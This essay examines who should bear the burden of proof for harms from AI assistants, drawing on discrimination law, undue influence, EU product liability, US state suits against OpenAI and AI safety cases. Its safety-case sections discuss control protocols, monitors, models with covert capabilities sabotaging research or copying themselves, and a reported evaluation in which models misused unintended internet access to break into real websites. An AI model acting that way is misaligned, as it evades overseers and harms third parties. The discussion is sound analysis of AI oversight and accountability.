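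Suppose a judge has heard all the evidence and thinks discrimination exactly as likely as not. Under the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine*, the employee loses, because the burden of persuading the court stays with her throughout. Under the European Court of Justice's ruling in *Danfoss*, she wins if she has shown that women earn less on average under an opaque pay system, because the employer then has to prove that the system doesn't discriminate.

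A regulator could copy either rule. Suppose a consumer group finds that the assistant's users have come to care less about loyalty to family than similar people who don't use it. If only the burden of production shifts, the company can answer that people whose family loyalty was already weakening were more likely to sign up, and offer some usage data in support. The consumer group must then show that this explanation is wrong. If the burden of persuasion shifts, the company must show that its explanation is right, which would probably take a randomised trial.

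The initial showing can't be too easy or too hard. A group that asked about a hundred unrelated attitudes would expect around five to show a significant gap by chance, at the usual 5% level. If any such gap were enough, nearly every company would carry the burden of proof, as the strong precautionary principle recommends. If the group had to run the trial itself, few complaints would shift the burden.

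Danfoss looks like the better precedent for AI, because outsiders can't see what in an assistant influences its users, just as the employees couldn't see what determined their pay. But the employer in Danfoss had designed its pay system and could have explained it. An AI company may hold all the records and still not know why its model affects users as it does. In that case, putting the burden on the company is more a decision about who should lose when nobody can explain the effect than a way to get an explanation.

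The pay gap was also suspicious only because European law already required equal pay for equal work, so there should have been no gap if nobody discriminated. No law specifies how much people should care about loyalty to their families, so a change in how much they care shows only that something happened.

### Trust and undue influence

English law sometimes presumes that a gift resulted from undue influence. Mary Allcard joined a Protestant sisterhood and in 1871 took vows of poverty, chastity and obedience. Its rules required her to regard the voice of the superior, Miss Skinner, as the voice of God, and to take no outside advice without permission. Allcard gave Miss Skinner about £7,000 in money and railway stock, most of which went on the sisterhood's charitable work. She left in 1879 and sued in 1885 for the stock that remained. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), the Court of Appeal held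 that the presumption applied, even though Miss Skinner had not acted dishonestly or kept anything for herself. Allcard still lost, because two of the three judges thought she had waited too long.

The House of Lords restated the rule in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), which decided eight appeals concerning wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. Claimants must show that they placed trust and confidence in the other person, and that the transaction calls for explanation. A gift calls for explanation if ordinary motives such as friendship, family ties or charity can't account for its size. In some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the court presumes influence and won't hear evidence against it. Claimants in these relationships must still show that the transaction calls for explanation, because otherwise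 even a child's birthday present to a parent would be suspect.

Once the claimant has shown these things, the other side must produce evidence that the claimant acted freely. If it produces nothing satisfactory, the court infers undue influence and can cancel the transaction. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading speech, treated this as a shift in the burden of production, so the claimant still has to prove undue influence on the evidence as a whole. The other side usually answers that the claimant had independent advice. That may not be enough, because Nicholls pointed out that people can fully understand a transaction and still enter into it under someone's influence.

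Some of this applies to an assistant that people confide in. Courts have not classed software with solicitors and doctors, so Anna would have to prove that she trusted the assistant, but six months of late-night transcripts would help her. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports a similar argument from the American states suing the company, that it engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust and then abuses that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice.

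A transaction that calls for explanation is harder to find. Anna pays perhaps £20 a month for the assistant, which is an ordinary fee. If she had given the company £40,000 after months of confiding in its assistant, a court might well presume undue influence. Instead, she stopped going to Mass. The company received nothing from that, except perhaps a more regular user, and there is no transaction for a court to cancel.

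A legislature could keep this way of shifting the burden but stop requiring a transaction. The company would have to answer whenever a user trusted its assistant and then underwent a change of outlook that called for explanation. Judges know roughly how much people ordinarily give to friends and charities, so they could see that £7,000 was unusual. They have no comparable idea of how fast people ordinarily lose their religion. Anna's priest thinks that a devout woman's ceasing to pray within six months needs explaining, while her sister thinks that Anna read some history and drew the obvious conclusion. Independent advice would also be hard to get, because almost anyone Anna might consult about God has a stake in the answer, whereas a solicitor can advise a wife about a mortgage without having a stake in the house.

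The doctrine also relies on the claimant getting free of the influence. Mary Allcard sued after she had left the sisterhood and stopped believing in its rules. In 1875 the idea of suing would probably have horrified her, and Anna, who is content, likewise has no wish to sue now.

### The European Union's liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law on compensation for people injured by defective products. It covers products, including software, that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. A claimant doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect".

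Claimants start with the whole burden of proving that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Under Article 9, if they present enough to make their claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. Rimkutė (2025), in *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, suggests that for an AI system this might mean logs, training data or internal performance records. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the company to present its evidence in a form that is easy to understand. The company can also obtain evidence from the claimant if it shows that it needs it for its defence, so Anna might have to hand over her diary.

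Article 10 then lets the court presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove. It presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence it should have disclosed.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use. Rimkutė gives the example of a cleaning robot that suddenly accelerates and injures someone.

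Once the court has established a defect, it also presumes that the defect caused any damage of the kind it typically causes. If a drone with a known navigation fault crashes into a greenhouse, the greenhouse's owner doesn't have to prove that the fault caused the crash.

A further presumption helps claimants who face "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or the causal link, especially because of technical or scientific complexity. If disclosure hasn't solved the problem, and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely, the court must presume it. Rimkutė reads this as a lower standard of proof. The directive gives no percentages, but suppose a country's courts normally want to be about 90 per cent sure, and the judge thinks it 60 per cent likely that a defect in an AI system led to an injury. The claimant would ordinarily lose, but under Article 10 the court presumes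 the defect, even if nobody can identify the flaw in the algorithm. The rule seems to add little in Ireland, where a civil claimant already has to show only that something is more likely than not.

The company may rebut any of these presumptions. In Rimkutė's account, a company that withholds evidence then carries the burden of proof and loses if the judge is still in doubt at the end, which is closer to *Danfoss* than to *Burdine*. The company also carries the burden if it argues that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, as it might well argue about slow changes in people's values.

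### Anna sues

Suppose the assistant goes on sale in January 2027 and Anna loses her faith by June. In 2031 she returns to the Church, comes to see the four years in between as a disaster, and sues the company under the directive.

The company might first argue that Anna is complaining about information, which the directive does not cover. An Austrian newspaper once told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The European Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and Rimkutė thinks this ruling survives the new directive. No court has settled whether it would apply to the assistant, and Anna could answer that the assistant is software, which the directive explicitly covers, and that its design determines what it tells her, while a newspaper only carries what someone wrote.

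The company might also argue that she is too late. She has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. She knew in June 2027 that she had stopped praying, so the company would say the deadline passed in June 2030. But she didn't think of it as damage until 2031.

If Anna gets past both objections, she can show the court her diary and transcripts and ask for the company's records of when it sent her notifications. If the company refuses to comply with an order to disclose them, the court presumes a defect. If it complies, the records might show that the company chose the hour of evening prayer because users were most likely to respond then. The court might even find that this broke the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques, and that the ban is a safety rule of the relevant kind. Anna would still struggle to prove that the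 notifications, rather than something else in her life, ended her faith. But if a study showed that they probably contributed, she could argue that proof is excessively difficult and ask the court to presume causation.

Anna still loses, even though she has done about as well as a claimant can on defect and causation. None of the presumptions covers the existence of damage, and Article 6 limits damage to death or personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health", certain damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Changed values are not on that list, so a judge might well stop the case at the disclosure stage, where Anna has to make a claim for compensation plausible before she can see the company's records.

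If Anna had become clinically depressed, she could claim for that, and for non-material losses resulting from the depression if national law allows it. But she lost her faith before any depression, so depression didn't cause that loss. A user who developed a psychosis after an assistant encouraged his delusions would have a much stronger case, because he could use every presumption Anna used and would also have a diagnosis.

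The list leaves out religious grievances, and Rimkutė notes that it also excludes invasions of privacy and discrimination, which European law treats as wrongs elsewhere. Member states may compensate other kinds of damage under their own laws, so a national parliament could add the corruption of a person's values, but it would have to define corruption without help from Article 10. The Danfoss ruling similarly doesn't explain why women should be paid equally. These rules help people prove that something happened and who caused it, after someone else has decided that it counts as a wrong.

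### Whether undue influence is an exception

Undue influence fits this pattern less neatly. In *Allcard v Skinner*, the judges objected to how Miss Skinner came to have Mary Allcard's property. They admired the sisterhood's work, and never decided that the sisterhood was bad for Allcard or that feeding the poor was a bad use of her money. The court could therefore object to her decision without holding that her values had become worse. The priest and the sister could accept a rule like that.

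A claimant under this rule also has to prove less than an authority enforcing the AI Act's ban on manipulation, which has to identify a manipulative technique. Allcard had to show only that she was under Miss Skinner's influence and that the gift was too large to explain by ordinary motives. Miss Skinner then had to show that Allcard had acted freely. This helps people who confide in an assistant whose workings they can't inspect.

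But the exception is only partial. Lord Justice Lindley explained that the law protects people from being forced, tricked or misled into parting with their property, but not from their own folly. A court still has to tell the two apart, and it relies on a shared sense of what people ordinarily do. The company could also rebut the presumption in Anna's original case by producing the transcripts, and her priest would still think she had been harmed. Undue influence lets a court avoid judging the outcome when the process was suspect, but the process in Anna's case was sound, so the doctrine would not help him.

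Lindley also called religious influence the most dangerous and most powerful of all. The doctrine developed partly to protect people from their spiritual advisers. A court that extended it to assistants would have to consider whether the priest's influence over Anna also needed explaining.

### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had proposed a second law in September 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. Claimants would have had to prove that a developer or user of an AI system broke a duty meant to prevent the damage, and that the system's output caused the damage. The court would then have presumed that the breach influenced the output, if that was reasonably likely. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

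The Commission published the proposal two months before ChatGPT appeared. In *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024) argued that easier access to evidence and a presumption about causation would not be enough for victims of large language models, whose behaviour is hard to predict. They wanted the EU to move towards strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove fault.

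The Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025. Rimkutė says the EU now has common liability rules only for AI products that injure consumers or other natural persons, and national law governs the rest. Claimants lost an easier way to prove causation, but the withdrawal made no difference to someone in Anna's position, because the proposal left each country to decide which kinds of damage count.

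### What the American states must prove

The largest current test of who must prove what about a chatbot is in American state courts. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the eight states accuse ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to kill themselves or others, and accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety testing. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. The company introduced a version for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that all the incidents in the suits may have happened before then.

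The states rely mainly on consumer-protection law. Iowa, for example, is suing under its Consumer Fraud Act, and Nebraska under three statutes, including one on the design of online services for children (Carolino, 2026, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*). The states have no equivalent of Article 10, so they bear the usual burden of proof, but they can use pre-trial discovery, which lets each side demand the other's documents.

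The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) sets out the legal tests most fully, in ten counts. To show deception, Florida must prove that OpenAI said, omitted or did something likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. To show an unfair practice, Florida relies on a test of whether the practice conflicts with settled public policy and is also unethical, oppressive or seriously harmful to consumers. It also pleads that the injury is substantial, that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it, and that consumers could not reasonably have avoided it. Florida argues under its product-liability law that ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect and that a safer design was feasible. If OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, the court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation.

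People will disagree about how to weigh the benefits. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits and for people's agency. Bird answered that the attorneys general refuse to accept this. Both would count a suicide as harm, but they disagree about how much harm is tolerable.

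Most of the injuries in these suits are of that kind. Florida comes nearest to alleging value corruption when it says that users have lost critical thinking skills and suffered cognitive decline, but these are losses of ability, and hardly anyone would call them an improvement. Its public nuisance claim goes further in its wording, alleging that OpenAI's conduct "subverts the public order, decency, or morals". A court that took "morals" seriously would face the same difficulty English juries had with "deprave and corrupt". Florida's case doesn't depend on that word, because the complaint also alleges harm to public health.

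The deception claims may matter more for someone like Anna, because the company's own promises supply part of the criterion. Suppose a company advertised its assistant as respectful of users' faith, but its internal studies showed that religious users who often talked to it tended to stop practising. A state could argue that the advertisement misled these users, and it would not first have to prove that losing one's faith is bad in general. It would still have to show that the advertisement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers to their detriment, and a believer who chose the product because of that promise has a plausible case. A company could avoid the claim by promising nothing about religion, or by warning users that long conversations might change their beliefs.

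## A structured argument put to an assessor

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. British nuclear regulators have worked with safety cases since 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on adapting them to AI. Without such a requirement, a company that advertises its assistant as respectful of users' faith may have to defend that promise in court, but only after people have relied on it. If a safety case is required, the company must state its claim before release and argue for it to an assessor who can reject it.

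### Piper Alpha and the parts of a safety case

On 6 July 1988 workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, took a safety valve off a pump for maintenance. The night shift didn't know this and started the pump. Gas escaped and exploded, and the fire that followed killed 167 men, many of them in the living quarters waiting for helicopters. A government inspector had visited a few weeks earlier and found little wrong.

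Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. He thought checking platforms against detailed rules had encouraged operators to comply with them and not think much further. He recommended that each operator work out for itself what could go wrong on its platform and explain to the regulator why its precautions were good enough. Regulations of 1992 made this compulsory. An operator could not run a platform until the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, had accepted its safety case.

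Suppose an operator's *top claim* is that a gas explosion near the pumps would not kill anyone in the living quarters. The operator breaks this into *sub-claims*, such as that the wall beside the pumps would hold, that smoke could not get into the quarters, and that everyone could reach a lifeboat. It supports each sub-claim with *evidence*, such as a test certificate for the wall. It also states the *context*, what the argument takes for granted, such as the number of people on board and the gas pressure. Engineers often draw the argument as a chart in Goal Structuring Notation, with boxes for the claims and arrows down to the evidence.

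A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a step in the argument even if the evidence is genuine. The wall's certificate may be accurate, but the manufacturer may have tested the wall against fire and not against a blast. On Piper Alpha, the firewalls could hold back burning oil, but the explosion broke them.

British operators must also show that they have made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith held that an employer must take a precaution unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. Suppose a blast wall costs £250,000 and would prevent an expected 0.05 deaths over the platform's life. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the wall's benefit is £100,000. The wall costs two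 and a half times its benefit, but the operator would probably still have to build it, because that cost is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate.

The calculation needs a value for the harm, but Anna's priest would pay almost anything to prevent a loss of faith like hers, while her sister would pay nothing.

### What the developer has to do

As under licensing, the developer carries the burden of production and the burden of persuasion. It also has to explain why its evidence supports its claim. A drug company can usually run the kinds of trial the regulator expects and submit the results. A developer making a safety case chooses the tests and must defend the choice, so an assessor can refuse a system that passed every test if the tests don't bear on the claim. Wasil and colleagues' affirmative safety, under which developers must keep risks below set thresholds, needs such an argument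 to connect the tests to the thresholds.

The burden of proof has force only if failing to meet it has consequences. An offshore operator without an accepted safety case has to stop work. AI developers have mostly written their safety arguments under their own policies, which they can change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. That may be a reasonable business judgment, but the burden is weak if a company can proceed when its safety argument fails.

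### Four ways to argue that an AI system is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer might argue that its systems won't cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths. The developer first describes the whole system and where it will run, then lists the outcomes it regards as unacceptable. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, for instance that nobody can steal the model. Then it divides the system into parts and argues that they are unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome, either individually or together. The total probability of such an outcome has to stay below a threshold; the paper gives 0.1 per cent as an example.

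They sort the arguments a developer could use into four types:

- *Inability*: the system could not cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting. A team of testers works out how someone might misuse the system, designs easier tasks that any such plan would require, and trains the system to do them. If it still fails, it probably could not carry out the plan.
- *Control*: the system might be able to cause the catastrophe, but the safeguards around it would prevent this. The testers assume that it is looking for the best way past the safeguards, and try to find that way themselves.
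- *Trustworthiness*: the system could cause the catastrophe despite the safeguards, but it reliably behaves as intended. The developer has to show that good behaviour in tests will continue after release, including on rare inputs that the tests missed. It may also have to show that the system isn't behaving well only until it gets a good opportunity to misbehave.
- *Deference*: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the system safe.

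Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as systems become more capable. Inability is the easiest argument to test, but it no longer holds once a model can do the tasks. In 2024 they judged that some trustworthiness arguments would need fundamental advances in research.

Since then researchers have written trial versions for particular risks, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) surveys several of them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, worked on two in 2025. The first is a control argument that an AI agent working inside a company won't leak confidential data. Its evidence comes from an exercise in which testers build models that try to leak data, and the argument depends on the testers being at least as good at this as a real misbehaving model. The second is an alignment argument about an agent that does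 AI research and might sabotage it. The developer would train the agent by having AI systems debate and point out flaws in each other's answers, and would then have to show that winning these debates correlates with honesty. Both are sketches for hypothetical systems, and both list the research that a real version would need.

Google DeepMind researchers led by Mary Phuong published an inability argument in the same year. They tested whether models could get around oversight and reason about their own situation, and proposed that a model failing these tests almost certainly could not cause severe harm by scheming against its developers.

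Anthropic has gone furthest in making such arguments about real products. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report found strong reassurance against plans that would need long, reliable and undetected work, but less against a single harmful act. Anthropic published it alongside a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and has since repeated the exercise for stronger models. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, but METR (2026) replied that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion.

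### An assessor judges Anthropic's argument

The misalignment section of Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) is close to a full safety case. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally, as they stood on 15 July 2026. It addresses the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with those systems or with the organisation's decisions, for example by falsifying safety research or copying itself to outside computers.

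The argument rests on eight claims. Anthropic distinguishes misalignment that it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is

P(it exists) × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

Most of the eight claims are that one of these factors is small. Two others are that Anthropic has considered the right dangers and that nobody has deliberately built misalignment into the models.

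The first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, supports most of the others. A model with such capabilities could plan or act against its overseers without leaving evidence they would find. If the models lack them, then the fact that Anthropic has seen no serious plotting is good evidence that there is none. As an example with invented numbers, if the chance of widespread hidden misalignment is 1 in 100, the chance that it leads to an attempted catastrophe is 1 in 10, and the chance that safeguards fail is 1 in 2, the risk is 1 in 2,000. If the models can hide what they are doing, Anthropic's clean record is much weaker evidence and its monitoring catches much less. The chance of misalignment might then rise to 1 in 10 and the chance that safeguards fail to 9 in 10, which makes the risk 18 times as high. Anthropic lists the possibility that the models have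 stronger covert capabilities than it believes among the limitations of its argument.

Three METR researchers assessed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

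So the assessor accepted the top claim but rejected much of the argument for it. That matters more in a safety case than in a court, where a defendant can win for reasons that the defence lawyer put badly. The developer has to persuade the assessor that the claim will hold for as long as people use the system. An argument from limited capability holds only until a sufficiently capable model arrives, and the developer would then have to rely on the safeguards and the training, which METR found much less convincing. A regulator with power over release, which METR lacked, might have approved these models and told Anthropic that the same argument would not be enough for their successors.

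*Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, also accepts the low rating but disputes several steps in the argument, including the claim that Anthropic would notice if its models did something seriously wrong. Anthropic's own experience provides a clear defeater for that claim. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

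The METR researchers describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the researchers made only small changes after hearing its comments.

### Justice and consent as claims in the argument

The danger in Anthropic's report is a catastrophe, which everyone agrees would be harmful. Some researchers have tried to extend the method to properties that people dispute. Christopher Burr and David Leslie, of the Alan Turing Institute in London, proposed *ethical assurance* in 2022. A team building a mental-health app, for example, would argue for claims such as "this app treats patients fairly" in the way engineers argue that a wall will hold, and would collect evidence at every stage from the first design to everyday use. The people affected would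 help decide what the claims should mean.

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023) provides a template. It is based on four principles from medical ethics, which are doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy and justice, with transparency in support. The top-level claim concerns justice and covers how benefits, remaining risks and effects on autonomy are distributed across groups of people. Separate sub-claims cover each of these for each group. The worked example is an imaginary robo-taxi service. A taxi might save its passengers time while putting cyclists, who never agreed to this, in slightly more danger. A conventional safety case could report only a low total number of injuries, but under this template the developer must also argue that it is fair for the cyclists to bear the risk.

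*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) puts this template at the top of a larger one. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The larger template connects the ethical argument to engineering arguments about the whole system and about its machine-learning parts, including general-purpose models. An assessor could then trace a broad claim about fairness down to a particular test result.

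These templates let an assessor see and question moral claims, but they can't make the claims true. Porter and colleagues offer theirs partly as a way for people to challenge a system.

### A safety case about users' values

A company that wanted to certify Anna's assistant might begin with the top claim "In ordinary use, this assistant does not corrupt its adult users' values." Of Clymer and colleagues' four types of argument, inability is hopeless, since an assistant that can explain how the gospels came to be written can change what someone believes about God. A control argument would need a monitor that recognises a corrupting conversation. Deference would mean asking an AI adviser whether Anna's values got worse, and her priest would want to know where the adviser got its views on faith. That leaves trustworthiness, and the company might support its top claim with four sub-claims:

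1. The assistant answers accurately and uses no covert techniques. (Evidence: an outside audit of conversations, notifications and design documents.)
2. It moves users' values no further, on average, than talking to a well-read friend would. (Evidence: a randomised trial.)
3. Users whose values do change still endorse the change a year later. (Evidence: a survey.)
4. The company would notice if any of this stopped being true, and would correct it. (Evidence: monitoring records, and tests in which staff plant a fault and see who finds it.)

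An assessor could raise plenty of ordinary doubts. The volunteers in the trial may be less lonely than the people who use the assistant at two in the morning. The survey may have missed users who regretted the change and deleted the app. The company can answer such doubts with more evidence, such as a trial that recruits lonely people or a survey that follows up those who left. (How well any test can measure values is a further problem.)

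The four sub-claims do not establish the top claim. Anna's priest can accept all four and still reply that the assistant corrupted her, because none of them concerns what she lost. The argument needs a definition of corruption as a premise to connect the sub-claims to the top claim.

The company could put a definition of corruption in the context box: "corruption means a lasting change in users' values that covert techniques cause, or that users do not endorse a year later." With that definition the step is valid, and the third and fourth sub-claims become easier to specify, because everyone knows what to ask in the survey and what to watch for afterwards. If the company instead used the priest's definition, under which losing a true faith is corruption, the top claim would be false, with Anna as the counterexample.

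Writing the definition down changes what the certificate means, though it doesn't settle who is right. The regulator would certify that the assistant does not corrupt users' values *as defined*, and the company could not honestly advertise more than that. The priest would know which sentence to dispute. The assessor could also run the same evidence through several definitions and report, for example, that the assistant passes under three of them and fails under one. A worried parish would learn more from that than from a bare approval.

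In this notation, a context box records what the argument takes for granted. Nobody has to defend its contents, so a company could put its most questionable assumption there. Anthropic's report shows both the benefit and the danger of explicit definitions. As Mowshowitz quotes it, a computation in a model is misaligned if it could affect the output and "a reasonable person with full understanding of the situation" would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, or inconsistent with the company's written principles for the model. That definition works well for sabotage, which hardly any reasonable person would defend, but it doesn't settle the disagreement between Anna's priest and her sister, who are both reasonable and fully understand her situation. In the same report, Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz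 thinks the new weapons threshold covers a narrower route to harm than the old one, and expects companies to adjust a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless.

An assessor could insist that the company move its definition of harm out of the context box and argue that it is the right one for certifying a general-purpose assistant. But a trial or an audit can't support that claim. The company could cite a statute or a public consultation, which amounts to saying that somebody else chose the definition. It would be simpler for the regulator to put the definition in the context box and leave the company to prove the rest.

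### Whether arguing for safety hides danger

The aerospace engineer Nancy Leveson made the best-known criticism of safety cases in a 2011 paper on their use in certification. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. This confirmation bias affects honest engineers as much as dishonest ones. Leveson thought that safety analysts should instead look for ways in which the system could cause an accident. She also complained that advocates had produced little careful evidence that safety cases work.

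Her criticism complicates the precautionary argument that a company will study its product more if it has to prove safety, because the company most wants to run studies that are likely to show the product is safe.

The standard example is an RAF Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe, and all fourteen men on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft over the previous few years, which should have identified this danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated, reported in 2009 that BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified. He thought the work suffered from a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than thirty years. A company might make a similar assumption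 about an AI assistant that millions of people already use without complaint.

Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to keep using safety cases, but to make them shorter, have people who knew the aircraft write them, and rename them "risk cases" so that the writers would remember to look for risks. Clymer and colleagues use the same name for a stronger remedy. They recommend that regulators review a safety case alongside a *risk case*, in which someone else argues that the system is dangerous, which in effect puts the system on trial. Leveson's search for accidents would then be done by someone who wants to find them.

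But the value of an independent challenge depends on the challenger. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the defence firm acting as independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, had endorsed the work without checking it properly. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR shares a research centre with some AI company employees, as it discloses, and some of its staff have close social ties to them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many METR staff from auditing Anthropic, and that METR has only the authority over Anthropic that the company allows it.

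Gyges is only partly right, since METR has publicly told Anthropic that one argument failed and that another was far from adequate. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. But Gyges is right about authority, and outsiders can't always check METR's reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR has also begun to write its own assessments instead of only reviewing those of developers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google,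 Meta and OpenAI. An assessor that starts from its own list of dangers is less likely to miss the ones the developer overlooked.

A second remedy is to write the doubts into the safety case. In Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed since 2020, whoever writes the case must look for doubts, called defeaters, and record each one with the reason they think they have answered it. Unanswered doubts stay in the document, and the assessor must decide whether to accept them. On the Nimrod, this would have made it harder to hand over a safety case with so many unresolved hazards, as long as somebody read it. For Anna's assistant, the company would have to record the priest's objection as unanswered, and the regulator would have to decide whether to grant the certificate with the objection still open.

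The third remedy is to assign a probability to each claim. If a top claim needs five independent sub-claims, and an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each, the assessor should be only about 77 per cent sure that all five hold. Readers who find every step convincing often overlook this. But sub-claims are seldom independent. Anthropic's other claims depend heavily on the one about covert capabilities, so a mistake there could invalidate several at once, and multiplying the probabilities would not account for this. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, two researchers at NASA, examined published methods of calculating confidence and found cases in which the methods gave implausible answers.

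*Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model is unable to help with serious cyberattacks. Several language models estimated the confidence in each basic claim, compared their reasons and revised their estimates, as panels of human experts sometimes do. Barrett and colleagues found the numbers hard to justify, but working them out exposed weak points and helped show which doubts to investigate first. Anthropic's 2026 report mostly uses words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". These are easier to defend than figures, but Mowshowitz and METR could both agree that the risk was "low" without anyone knowing whether they meant the same thing.

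## Limit the burden to harms that everyone recognises

METR and Mowshowitz disputed parts of Anthropic's argument, but they took for granted that a catastrophe would be bad. Most recent American proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, require proof only about harms that nobody disputes, such as mass death or enormous financial loss. They leave other harms to users, markets, courts and researchers. Few people defend this approach as a theory of the burden of proof, and legislators mostly adopt it through the definitions they write.

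California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has an influential definition of catastrophic risk. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

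### The case for a short list

Anna's priest and her sister both think a man-made epidemic would be terrible. A law limited to such harms can place a heavy burden on developers without taking sides on her faith. It also satisfies Gaus's demand for reasons that every reasonable citizen can accept, and keeps the presumption of liberty for everything else.

A short list also limits what officials can do. A regulator who dislikes Anna's assistant can't refuse to certify it because it is bad for users, though an official might do so under a test like the FDA's "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The company can work out in advance which studies matter, such as whether beginners plan a biological attack better with the model than with a search engine.

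One reason to treat the two sorts of harm differently is that an epidemic kills people who never used the model, whereas Anna can change assistants. If enough believers want an assistant that answers from within their faith, a Catholic publisher can sell them one, and nobody has to decide for the whole country.

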